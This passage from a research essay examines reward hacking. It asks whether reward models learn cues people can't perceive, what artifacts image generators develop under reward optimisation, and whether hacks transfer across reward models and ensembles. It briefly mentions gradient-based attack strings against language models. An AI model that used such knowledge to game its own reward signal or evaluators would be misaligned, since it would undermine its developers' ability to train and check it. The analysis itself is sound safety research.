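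The same thing happens with correlations. In this example, the list would have a correlation of 0.31 with people's choices and 1.00 with the reward model's ranking, even though the model gives the list exactly the right weight. This is because the model always ranks a given pair the same way, while people's choices vary. A stronger correlation for the model is therefore weak evidence that it gives a cue too much weight. A correlation with the opposite sign from people's is much stronger evidence, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found this on average.

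This also affects how we should read the largest study of the question. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each comparison paired two answers to the same question, and the one with more net votes counted as the winner. They measured reliance on style by correlating a reward model's predictions with which answer was longer and, separately, with which had more formatting.

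Voters tended to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, and the reward models' predictions followed these cues more closely than the votes did. But this reliance tended to shrink with more data or a larger model. When the longer answer had won, a reward model was right 82% of the time from very early in training. When the shorter answer had won, its accuracy started at 57% and improved steadily. When reward models chose the best of 256 chatbot responses to each prompt, their choices got shorter as training went on.

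Wang and colleagues interpret the early stage as over-reliance on features that are easy to spot. It could also be the best the model can do at that point. If voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time and a reward model can measure only length, it should pick the longer answer every time. The correlation with length is then 1.00 for the reward model and 0.20 for the voters. As the model gets better at judging content, it relies less on length, and its correlation with length falls. Either way, a policy could exploit the early model by adding words without the content that usually comes with them.

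The two studies are compatible. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a version of the Skywork data with about 80,000 comparisons, and their reward models may be at a stage that would end with more data. WorldPM had nearly 200 times as many comparisons. The sources also differ. People write most StackExchange answers, so recognising a particular chatbot would do little to help a reward model trained on them predict preferences. If judging content better reduces a reward model's reliance on stand-ins in general, it should also reduce its reliance on invisible ones. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues measured only length and formatting.

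### Reading features out of the data

Researchers tested length and jargon because they had already noticed them. A less selective approach is to let a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Gorton and Lewis used on image classifiers, find the differences that matter. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied this to seven preference datasets:

1. Turn each of the two responses into an embedding (a numerical summary) and subtract one from the other.
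2. Train an autoencoder to describe each difference with about four directions out of 32.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a direction is strong, and ask it to say in words how the responses differ.
4. Have another language model apply this description to 300 other pairs. Discard the direction if the results don't match its actual values significantly better than chance.
5. Estimate how each remaining direction affects people's choices, after allowing for length.

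Many of the results are familiar. In data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, headings and lists raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, while refusing the request lowered it by 31. Others are harder to guess. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered the chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. The examples suggest that sustainability had little to do with people's questions, rather than that people objected to it. A reward model could easily learn to mark down responses that emphasise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

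Some preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained on a mixture of such datasets may therefore learn a compromise that suits none of them.

Movva and colleagues also checked that one of these features, refusal, influences a reward model. A model trained on the LMArena data picked the safest response on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They took the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

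To estimate how much of what a reward model learns can be put into words, Movva and colleagues predicted people's choices from the 32 directions and compared the result with a fine-tuned reward model. The directions averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766 on AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. By their calculation, the directions account for an average of 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

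Much of the other third probably has more ordinary causes than features people can't name or see. The directions also achieved 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, which implies that roughly a third of the shortfall is information that the embeddings contain but the 32 directions miss. The rest is information that the reward model can use but the embeddings don't contain, which might include rare but obvious faults or subtle differences in meaning.

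The 67% isn't a reliable estimate of the visible share either. A direction that the language model describes as "uses headings and lists" may also respond to wording that often accompanies lists, and the check in step 4 requires only a significant match with the description. More importantly, that step discards any direction that nobody can describe. This makes sense for a method meant to explain preference data to developers, but a search for invisible features should keep such directions if they predict people's choices.

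Autoencoders can also go inside the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of autoencoder features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the response and wᵢ is its weight, learned from preference data. The version based on Llama 3 8B has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time. GPT-4o labels the features from passages that activate them. One with a positive weight seems to respond to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations. Changing a weight changes how much that feature contributes to the score, but doesn't affect the scores of responses without the feature.

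With such a model, researchers could add up how much of a score comes from features that have no sensible label. The labels could be wrong, though, because they describe whatever stands out in the passages. A feature that tracks the frequency of "the" could get a label for a topic that the passages happen to share.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects features without naming them first. It runs preferred and rejected answers through an existing language model and finds the 128 autoencoder features that are active more often in the preferred answers and the 128 that are active more often in the rejected ones. A small network trained on only these 256 directions and about 1,000 comparisons picked out truthful answers more accurately than the full reward models tested. Much of the information a reward model needs is therefore already present in the language model it starts from.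 This selection method could pick up features that people can't see in the text as easily as ones they can, but the answers in these datasets differ in truthfulness or safety, which people can judge by reading the answers.

Responses can differ in many ways that a short list of named reasons doesn't capture. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list reasons for preferring one option to another and condense them into a few named dimensions. For chatbot responses, 15 dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between embeddings. Most of the remaining variation may not affect people's choices. In two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, each with about 450 people, steering a preference model towards the named dimensions made it better at predicting new choices. With few choices to learn from, the unnamed differences seem to have added more noise than signal.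 Large preference datasets might be different, because more comparisons would make it easier to detect faint patterns that do predict choices.

### Looking for features that people can't see

Reward models overweight some cues that predict people's choices, but researchers tested cues that people can see, and chose most of them because they have names. The autoencoder study began without a list of cues, but it kept only features that a language model could describe. None of these studies measures whether reward models use predictive features that people cannot perceive.

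The closest evidence comes from training policies directly on preference data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) builds on earlier work in which an algorithm selected comparisons from an ordinary preference dataset. Language models trained on these comparisons became more sycophantic than models trained on a random selection, even though the comparisons looked unrelated to sycophancy. The effect appeared in several language models. Preference data can evidently carry a signal that readers don't notice, but here an algorithm introduced the signal by choosing the comparisons, and the experiments involved no separate reward model. They don't show that people's ordinary choices contain such signals or that reward models learn them.

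People's explanations of their own choices are also of limited help. In Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the four features active in each pair, and 60.4% matched at least one. The rate for randomly chosen inactive features was 33.3%. People evidently mention many of the features the autoencoder finds. But when an explanation doesn't mention a feature, the feature may have swayed the person unnoticed, the person may have written only a short note, or the feature may have had no effect on the choice.

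A direct test could start with the method of Li and colleagues, who showed raters 45 altered pairs for each type of change, mixed with pairs of identical videos, to confirm that people could see the change. Researchers looking for invisible features would use the same procedure but keep the changes that people can't distinguish from no change. Such a change might be a generator's faint texture in images, or a shift in the frequency of common words from one chatbot's habits to another's in text. Researchers would then check whether the pattern predicts people's choices in held-out comparisons and whether adding it raises the reward model's score.

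Researchers would still need to ask people which version they prefer, and require them to choose one. Raters who can't see a difference will call the pair a tie if allowed to, even though they might pick one version more than half the time when they have to choose. An even split in these forced choices would mean that the pattern is only a proxy for something else.

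## Image generators trained through a reward model

Studies of preference data have not settled whether reward models learn predictive patterns that people can't see. Another way to look for such patterns is to train an image generator on reward gradients and examine its images. Reports of reward hacking in image generators describe harsh colours, excess detail, noise, repeated patterns and malformed objects. People could see all of these artifacts by the time they were reported, but some may have started as patterns too faint to notice, so each artifact needs its own explanation.

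### How the gradient reaches the generator

Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, freezes the weights of a pretrained image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.4) and uses the reward gradient to train a small set of added weights. Backpropagating through only the last few denoising steps works better than through all 50, because gradients tend to explode over many steps. On Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on people's choices between two images, the original generator averaged 0.270. Training raised this to 0.303 when backpropagating through all 50 steps, 0.350 through the last five, and 0.347 through only the last one.

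ReFL, an earlier method, stops denoising at a random point in the last 20 steps and predicts the finished image in one step. It then backpropagates the reward's gradient through only that prediction.

The most effective versions therefore take their gradient from the end of denoising. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) shows that early steps determine the kind of image and late steps add fine detail, so a gradient taken from the end might favour changes in texture. It can still alter the whole image, because the same weights operate at every step. When Clark and colleagues used the trained weights only at the end of denoising, the images changed substantially only if the weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps.

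### Reward gradients for text

For text, the usual way to get a derivative past the choice of a token is Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the choice with a blend of tokens. Suppose token i has probability πᵢ. If we add random noise gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution to each log πᵢ and take the token with the highest total, we pick each token with exactly the right probability. The blend instead gives token i the weight

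yᵢ = exp(β(gᵢ + log πᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β(gⱼ + log πⱼ))

The weights vary smoothly with the probabilities, so the chain rule applies. A large β puts nearly all the weight on one token. *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (2025) uses this method to pass a reward's gradient back through models that denoise sequences of tokens.

A reward model could make large errors when it scores a blend, such as 70% of one word and 30% of another, because no preference dataset contains such inputs. *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) describes a common variant that passes a real token forward and uses the blend only to compute the derivative. The reward model then receives ordinary text, but the gradient is biased.

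Most language models still train on scores alone, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) lists PPO and two similar methods as the usual choices. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) let a language model reason in blends of tokens, but they also use reinforcement learning to train it. According to *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, a method could in principle pass derivatives back through every step of such reasoning, but an earlier one that did so ran into strong computational limits.

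*Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026) comes closer to training on reward gradients. Its method uses the gradient to propose token replacements, computes the exact reward of each edited text, and trains the policy on the edits that raise the reward. Attackers use the same kind of gradient calculation to find strings that make language models misbehave. Checking the exact reward doesn't remove edits that raise it through a fragile feature or a bug. This research is mainly about making such training work, so the evidence on what reward gradients amplify still comes from images.

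### Early results, from 2023 and 2024

In one of the first experiments, in 2023, Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, now an old generator, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts and a predictor of aesthetic quality as the reward. The images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time.

This loss of diversity can occur even when the reward model measures people's preferences perfectly. Jena and colleagues point out that the training objective is an average over the images a generator produces, so it is highest when every image is the single highest-scoring one. The aesthetic predictor also ignores the prompt, so the same picture scores highest for every animal. Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse with dropout, which switches off parts of the predictor at random, at rates as high as 95%. It didn't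 help, and Jena and colleagues explain that dropout creates another reward with its own best image. We therefore can't tell from the loss of diversity whether a generator is exploiting features or bugs.

Differences between reward models are more informative. Generators each trained on one of three reward models (the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 or PickScore, which was trained on choices by users of a web app) produced quite different images from the same starting noise. Training on HPSv2 led to more colourful and less photographic images. A style learned from the 45 animal prompts also appeared in pictures of other subjects, much as a universal perturbation works on many images. Some generators trained on human preferences added elaborate detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

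Clark and colleagues also used an ordinary image classifier as the reward. They prompted the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and trained it until the classifier labelled the result a cat. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the classifier's reliance on texture.

This experiment resembles the attacks of Ilyas and colleagues, except that it adjusts the generator's weights instead of individual pixels. Real cats have cat-like fur, so the generator exploited at least one useful feature, though one that people can see. The images may also contain faint noise that affects only this classifier. A second, independently trained classifier could have helped detect such noise, but Clark and colleagues report only the pictures.

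Another of their rewards measured how much an image changes when it is compressed as a JPEG and then decompressed, so images that are hard to compress score well. This reward had no learned component. Over-optimising it produced strong high-frequency texture and a loss of recognisable content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. Generators can evidently produce a lot of fine texture when a reward favours it. The octopus also shows that malformed objects can appear without a reward model that has learned anything about limbs. Moving a generator far enough from its original training may be enough to cause them.

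*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient training with other methods on Stable Diffusion 2. The reward model was ImageReward, trained on 137,000 expert comparisons. People then judged the images.

| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Rank in human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
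| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Their reinforcement learning | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

A fifth method diverged during training and ranked last. ReFL had by far the highest reward, but its images were often too detailed and contained high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients.

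ReFL also pushed the score much further than the other methods did, so it isn't a fair test of that idea. DRaFT and reinforcement learning make a better comparison because their ImageReward scores were nearly equal. People still preferred the images from reinforcement learning, and DRaFT's aesthetic score fell below the original generator's. But this supports the hypothesis only weakly, because the reinforcement learning method also kept training on ordinary images to limit over-optimisation, which DRaFT, as Clark and colleagues describe it, does not do.

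### Similar artifacts without reward gradients

If reward gradients caused most of the artifacts, reinforcement learning should largely avoid them. In January 2026, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found many of them in a generator trained without reward gradients. They used Janus-Pro, which builds an image from discrete tokens, in versions with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

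- HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present
- ORM, a multimodal language model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

HPS led to vivid, oversaturated images, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. With all four rewards, some images contained distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head.

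To test whether reward models penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair had the same prompt, and people had marked one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. The table shows how often each reward model scored the clean image higher.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
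| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match to prompt) | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

Hong and colleagues describe this as a blind spot that the generator exploits. For the rewards they trained on, their results support the blind spot but not the exploitation. Grounding DINO and ORM gave most pairs equal scores, and otherwise favoured the clean image about three times as often as the faulty one. HPS favoured the clean image about half the time. Malformed objects would therefore probably have gained the generator little or no reward on average. Only the aesthetic predictor and MANIQA favoured the faulty images more often than chance would readily explain, and Hong and colleagues didn't train on either.

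It's also unclear how many of the artifacts came from training. Hong and colleagues built a detector by asking a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and tracked its score during training. None of the four rewards meaningfully improved the score, so training failed to remove artifacts, but the original model may already have produced many of them.

To measure realism, they had GPT-4o rate images from a benchmark called WISE:

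| Reward used in training | 1B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.3550 | 0.5470 |
| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.4745 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5170 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5800 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5697 |

Realism rose with every reward in the smaller model. In the larger one, it fell with HPS and Grounding DINO but rose with the other two. Adding the artifact detector as an extra reward raised realism in every case, to between 0.55 and 0.67. GPT-4o rated the images, however, and it may miss faults that people would notice.

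Other work on reinforcement learning reports similar problems. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, lists artifacts and oversaturated colours late in training. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. They use the word "backpropagating" for the reward, but mean that every denoising step gets the same final score. They argue that late steps can do little except amplify detail, because the main structure is already fixed. If so, some excess detail comes from which denoising steps a method applies the reward to, whether or not it uses gradients.

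The artifacts can also appear when the generator's weights are frozen. *MIRA* (2025) examines methods that use the reward gradient only to choose the starting noise. These methods also often produce unnatural images with high contrast and oversaturated colours.

Reward gradients can still do considerable damage. *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) trained SANA-Sprint, a generator that needs only a few denoising steps, directly on differentiable rewards. This added drastic artifacts, which, according to the paper, contributed heavily to the higher reward scores. With four denoising steps, the generator's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt specifies, fell from 0.73 to 0.62. The paper's own method, which adjusts only the starting noise and penalises large changes to it, reached 0.77 with one extra network evaluation.

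A KL penalty seems to help less than the linear example predicted. In that example, the penalty changed which features supplied the gain. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that it mainly slowed training, and that generators trained with and without it showed similar hacking at similar rewards. One possible reason is that the exact KL divergence is hard to compute for a diffusion model, and the usual substitute might restrain faint textures less than the exact penalty would. Jena and colleagues describe this substitute, which penalises squared differences between the noise predictions of the original and trained generators.

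Saturation, repeated structures and malformed objects clearly don't depend on reward gradients. There is a stronger case that fine noise does, because pathwise training can follow small variations in the score that a noisier policy would average out. To measure the difference, researchers would have to train the same generator on the same reward model with and without reward gradients, stop both runs at equal scores, and compare the images.

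### Are less accurate reward models easier to hack?

If the method explains only part of the problem, the reward model may explain more. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* proposes that reward models that are worse at predicting human choices are easier to hack. It tested four of them on two datasets of people's preferences between images:

| Reward model | Choices predicted correctly | Typical damage when over-optimised |
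|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.3% | Pixelated texture, lost detail |
| HPS | 72.9% | Oversaturation, distorted sharpness, vertical stripes |
| ICT | 87.6% | Overly smooth, lacking depth |
| HP | 88.5% | Edge artifacts, oversaturated colour transitions |

The paper calls the first two weak and the last two strong. It then used DRaFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on all four together, passing the reward gradient back through the last two denoising steps. Every 100 training steps, GPT-4o compared the images with examples of the damage typical of each reward model. If it recognised a reward model's typical damage, the system dropped that model and went back to an earlier checkpoint. HPS was dropped at step 200 and CLIP at step 600. ICT and HP showed no breakdown by step 800.

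Both weak models failed before either strong one, as the hypothesis predicts. With only four models, this would happen one time in six if the order were random. The order of the first two failures goes against the hypothesis, since HPS predicts choices much better than CLIP but failed 400 steps earlier. All four rewards shaped the same images, so attributing a failure to one of them depends on GPT-4o recognizing the damage that reward typically causes. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases.

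Scores from the same paper make it harder to blame HPS for the hacking. They cover 50 images per checkpoint for one prompt, in a case where human experts judged that HPS caused hacking from step 200 onwards. As the images deteriorated between steps 100 and 500, the average scores from the two supposedly weak models fell, from 0.2556 to 0.2238 for HPS and from 0.2879 to 0.1592 for CLIP. The average scores from the two strong models rose, from 0.7835 to 0.8658 for ICT and slightly for HP. If the generator had been exploiting HPS, the HPS score should have risen.

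After 400 steps of training on CLIP alone, CLIP's score had risen by 7.3% and ICT's by 6.2%, while HPS's had fallen by 2.8% and HP's by 4.4%. One of the two models whose scores fell is strong and the other is weak. What a reward model measures may matter more here than its accuracy, since CLIP and ICT both mainly measure whether the image matches the text.

Human judgements offer some support for the hypothesis. Ten annotators preferred images from the paper's method 74% of the time over images from a generator trained on HPS alone, and 61% of the time over images from one trained on HP alone. This suggests that HP, the more accurate of the two rewards, gave better images than HPS. The study didn't include generators trained on CLIP or ICT alone.

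The strong models' accuracy may also be inflated on one of the two test datasets, because that dataset comes from the same earlier paper as ICT and HP. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, not on human preferences, so its low accuracy is weak evidence of how noise in preference data affects hacking.

The paper lists the idea as an assumption, and its data don't establish it. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt a simple link, because a less accurate reward model can be harder to exploit if it loses accuracy by giving up fragile features. In the linear example, adversarial training made the reward model less accurate but much less dependent on the faint texture.

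The paper also observes that each reward model causes similar damage under different training methods, and concludes that hacking is systematic rather than random noise. The damage to the images is systematic, but it could still come from bugs, because an unchanged reward model keeps the same bugs and every method that optimises against it could find them. To rule this out, researchers would have to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons and see whether the same damage returns.

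### Which explanation fits each artifact

Saturated colour looks most like a visible cue. HPS and HP both lead to it, and PickScore appears to as well, since *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes drastic shifts in contrast, vibrancy and colour in hacked generators. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o rated the larger model's images as more attractive after HPS training (0.65, up from 0.55) but less realistic. If people tend to prefer somewhat more colourful images, a reward model would learn to favour colour, and a generator could then add far more of it than people like. The early improvement in DRaFT's images fits this explanation.

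Researchers could easily collect the missing evidence by measuring the saturation of each image in the original preference pairs and counting how often raters preferred the more saturated one. Neither Clark and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report such a count. Clark and colleagues found that training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to about 0.288, roughly a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. This agreement between reward models is weaker evidence than it looks, because both started from the same pretrained network and may have inherited a preference for certain images from it.

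*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports another account, from *GARDO*, in which generators move toward images where the reward model is uncertain. This account fits colour saturation as well as it fits bugs in the reward model. A reward model has no data on colours stronger than any in its training images, so it will be uncertain about them even if colour really predicts people's choices within the normal range.

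Excess detail is probably also a visible cue. It appeared with both ImageReward and the preference models that Clark and colleagues used, and people might reasonably prefer the more detailed of two ordinary images. As with saturation, none of the researchers measured whether they do. Yan and colleagues' point about late denoising steps would explain why detail is especially easy to add.

Repeated patterns probably have several causes. Clark and colleagues rewarded a generator for the total score of the strawberries that a detector found in a bowl of fruit, and it produced bowls with more and more strawberries. Adding strawberries directly raises that total, so neither a non-robust feature nor a bug is needed to explain the repetition. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* also reports repetitive structures and missing backgrounds with verifiable rewards, and finds this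 hacking more severe than with human-preference rewards.

Vertical stripes are a better candidate for a bug. Among the four reward models above, only HPS was associated with them, and it's hard to see why people would prefer striped images. But the stripes could also be the visible form of a faint texture that an image generator left in the preference data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists high-frequency grid patterns as a common artifact and mentions hidden noise in training data as a possible cause. Many reward models divide an image into square patches before processing it. If the stripes or grids have the same spacing as the patches, the reward model's design would be the more likely source.

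The high-frequency noise from ReFL is the artifact most likely to have started out invisible to people. It could be a non-robust predictive feature or a bug. ReFL raised ImageReward by 1.12 points and the separate aesthetic score by only 0.06, but these published scores don't show which it is, because both cover the whole image, including its colours and composition.

Researchers could test this by first isolating the noise, subtracting a smoothed copy of each image from the original. They would then check whether the noise pattern predicts choices in held-out preference pairs, and whether adding it faintly to ordinary images also raises the score from a version of ImageReward retrained on new comparisons.

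## Whether hacks carry over from one reward model to another

Checking whether a hack transfers to other reward models is the best available test of whether it exploits a feature or a bug, because researchers can run it without knowing which pattern the hack uses. Independently trained reward models should share patterns that really predict people's choices, but not errors from fitting noise.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes two logistic regressions that classify handwritten 3s and 7s. They are trained on different subsets of the images but end up with similar weights, so an image altered to fool one tends to fool the other. The same happened with the linear reward model when a second model was trained on fresh comparisons.

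### What two reward models can share

A hack's transfer from one reward model to another is strong evidence for a predictive feature only if the two models have little else in common. But many leading open reward models start from the same few pretrained networks, especially Llama and Gemma.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the pretrained network explained 27% of the variance in the differences between their token rankings.

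Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, but a similar gap between these models and ones based on Qwen still remained. A hack that exploits such a bias could carry over to every reward model built on Llama, even if the bias predicts nothing in the preference data.

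Training two reward models on the same comparisons causes a similar problem, because both can fit the same accidents in the data. But using comparisons from different sources can make a real pattern look like a bug. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes preference data in which responses that often mentioned "AI" also tended to be better. Reward models trained on these data preferred such responses in 62.6% to 96.8% of test pairs that were otherwise almost the same. Four reward models trained elsewhere preferred them in only 12.9% to 30.3%. A transfer test against the outside models would have counted this preference as a bug, even though mentioning AI did predict choices in the original dataset.

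The most informative test would therefore use different pretrained networks and separate samples of comparisons from the same source, but none of the tests below does both.

### Ensembles as transfer tests

In 2023, two groups studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, as a defence against reward hacking. An ensemble helps when its members disagree about a hacked output, so these studies also show how much hacking carries over from one reward model to another.

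*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used five reward models at a time. All five started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled the comparisons and judged the results in place of people. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

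They generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from their average, prevented over-optimisation. Taking a plain average did not when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the results noticeably worse.

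A pattern that all five models had learned from the data would have survived, so much of the hacking must have come from errors that differed between training runs. The larger benefit with noisy labels is also consistent with these errors coming from fitting noise. But the 7-billion-parameter model that stood in for people could have hidden some hacking. If it also rewarded a faint pattern, outputs with more of that pattern would have counted as better.

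Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and also varied the pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, using different random seeds for the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. For the largest size on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

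The reward models agreed much less about which output was best. When two of the largest summarisation models scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked the same one highest 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 40% of the time if they didn't.

In the published scores, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from the largest reward models by 2.21 points when the same model chose and scored the summaries. The average rose by only 1.68 points, or 76% as much, when reward models with a different pretrained network scored the same summaries. The table gives this percentage for each reward model size.

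| Task | Parameters | Same pretrained network | Different pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 220 million | 94% | 80% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 770 million | 92% | 74% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | 3 billion | 89% | 76% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 220 million | 92% | 78% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 770 million | 90% | 79% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 3 billion | 89% | 81% |

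For the largest summarisation models, about 11% of the gain was specific to one fine-tuning run and another 13% to one pretrained network. An experiment that varied only the fine-tuning seed would have missed more than half of the gain that did not carry over to other reward models.

The share that carried over fell only from 76.4% for the best of two summaries to 75.9% for the best of 64. We'd expect this from ordinary disagreement between models. If two models' scores are normally distributed with the same spread and have correlation ρ, choosing outputs with one model raises the other's average score by ρ times as much, however many outputs there are to choose from. Picking from 64 summaries therefore doesn't seem to reach the rare outputs that one model greatly overrates. Reinforcement learning goes further, and as it continued, the reward models agreed less about the policy's outputs,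 especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### An upper bound on predictive features

The 76% that carried over includes real improvements in the summaries as well as two kinds of hacking, which exploit predictive features that people don't value and errors that all the models share. If half of it, 38 points out of 100, was real improvement, the hacking would be the other 38 points plus the 24 that didn't carry over. Predictive features could then account for at most 38 of those 62 points, or 61%. To measure the real improvement instead of assuming it, researchers would need people to judge the summaries.

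The bound assumes that all the reward models learn the same predictive features. This is reasonable here, because the models have the same design, were trained on the same comparisons, and were pretrained on text from the same collection. Those similarities also make the models likely to make the same errors, so the true share could be well below the bound.

One hack that survived ensembling was putting lists in replies. Training on the assistant task raised the proportion of replies that contained lists to roughly 50%, both for an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models and for three of its members. In the preference data, lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies. Lists by themselves therefore predicted almost nothing about which reply people preferred, but the preference for them carried over between reward models. They may have been useful only in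 combination with something else, such as length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest another explanation, that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way once outputs move far from the training data.

Other shared hacks look more like useful features that training exaggerated. With the summarisation ensemble, the summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. The summaries people preferred were also slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and copied slightly more. Length and copying are visible cues, so these hacks don't show that hidden features carry over.

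Ensembles still reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues scored the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. With the smallest summarisation reward models and the weakest KL penalty, training on a single reward model gave an average score of −1.78, while training on the average of five separately pretrained ones gave −0.82. With a penalty ten times as strong, both methods gave about −0.4, so the ensemble had removed much of the hacking but not all of it.

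The damage that remained may not be the part due to predictive features. The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons, so it would probably also reward a pattern that predicted the preferred response in them but didn't make a response better. A second judge, a language model that had never seen those comparisons, found more hacking than the larger reward model did. The extra hacking could have come from predictive features or from errors that the shared comparisons produced.

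Eisenstein and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) varied the comparisons instead, by training two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset. They then trained a policy on one of the models. Both models' scores rose, but they diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because the reward models had the same pretraining data, some of the rise in the other model's score could still have come from errors the two models shared.

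According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later work reduced the computation that ensembles need, for example by attaching several scoring heads to one network or by averaging the weights of several models. Heads on one network share almost all their parameters, so their agreement is poor evidence that they have learned a predictive feature.

### Tests on text since 2025

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that attacks on one reward model transferred weakly and that attacks did not transfer between two others. However, they had trained the attacks to score badly with a second reward model, which makes low transfer likely.

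*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that hacks did carry over when the text was readable. A language model learned to write preambles, which are instructions that another model receives before it answers a question. Its reward was the score that a third model, Command R+, gave the answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku also scored these answers higher than the alternatives, although none of them had judged answers during training. Detection methods flagged these answers almost as rarely as normal ones.

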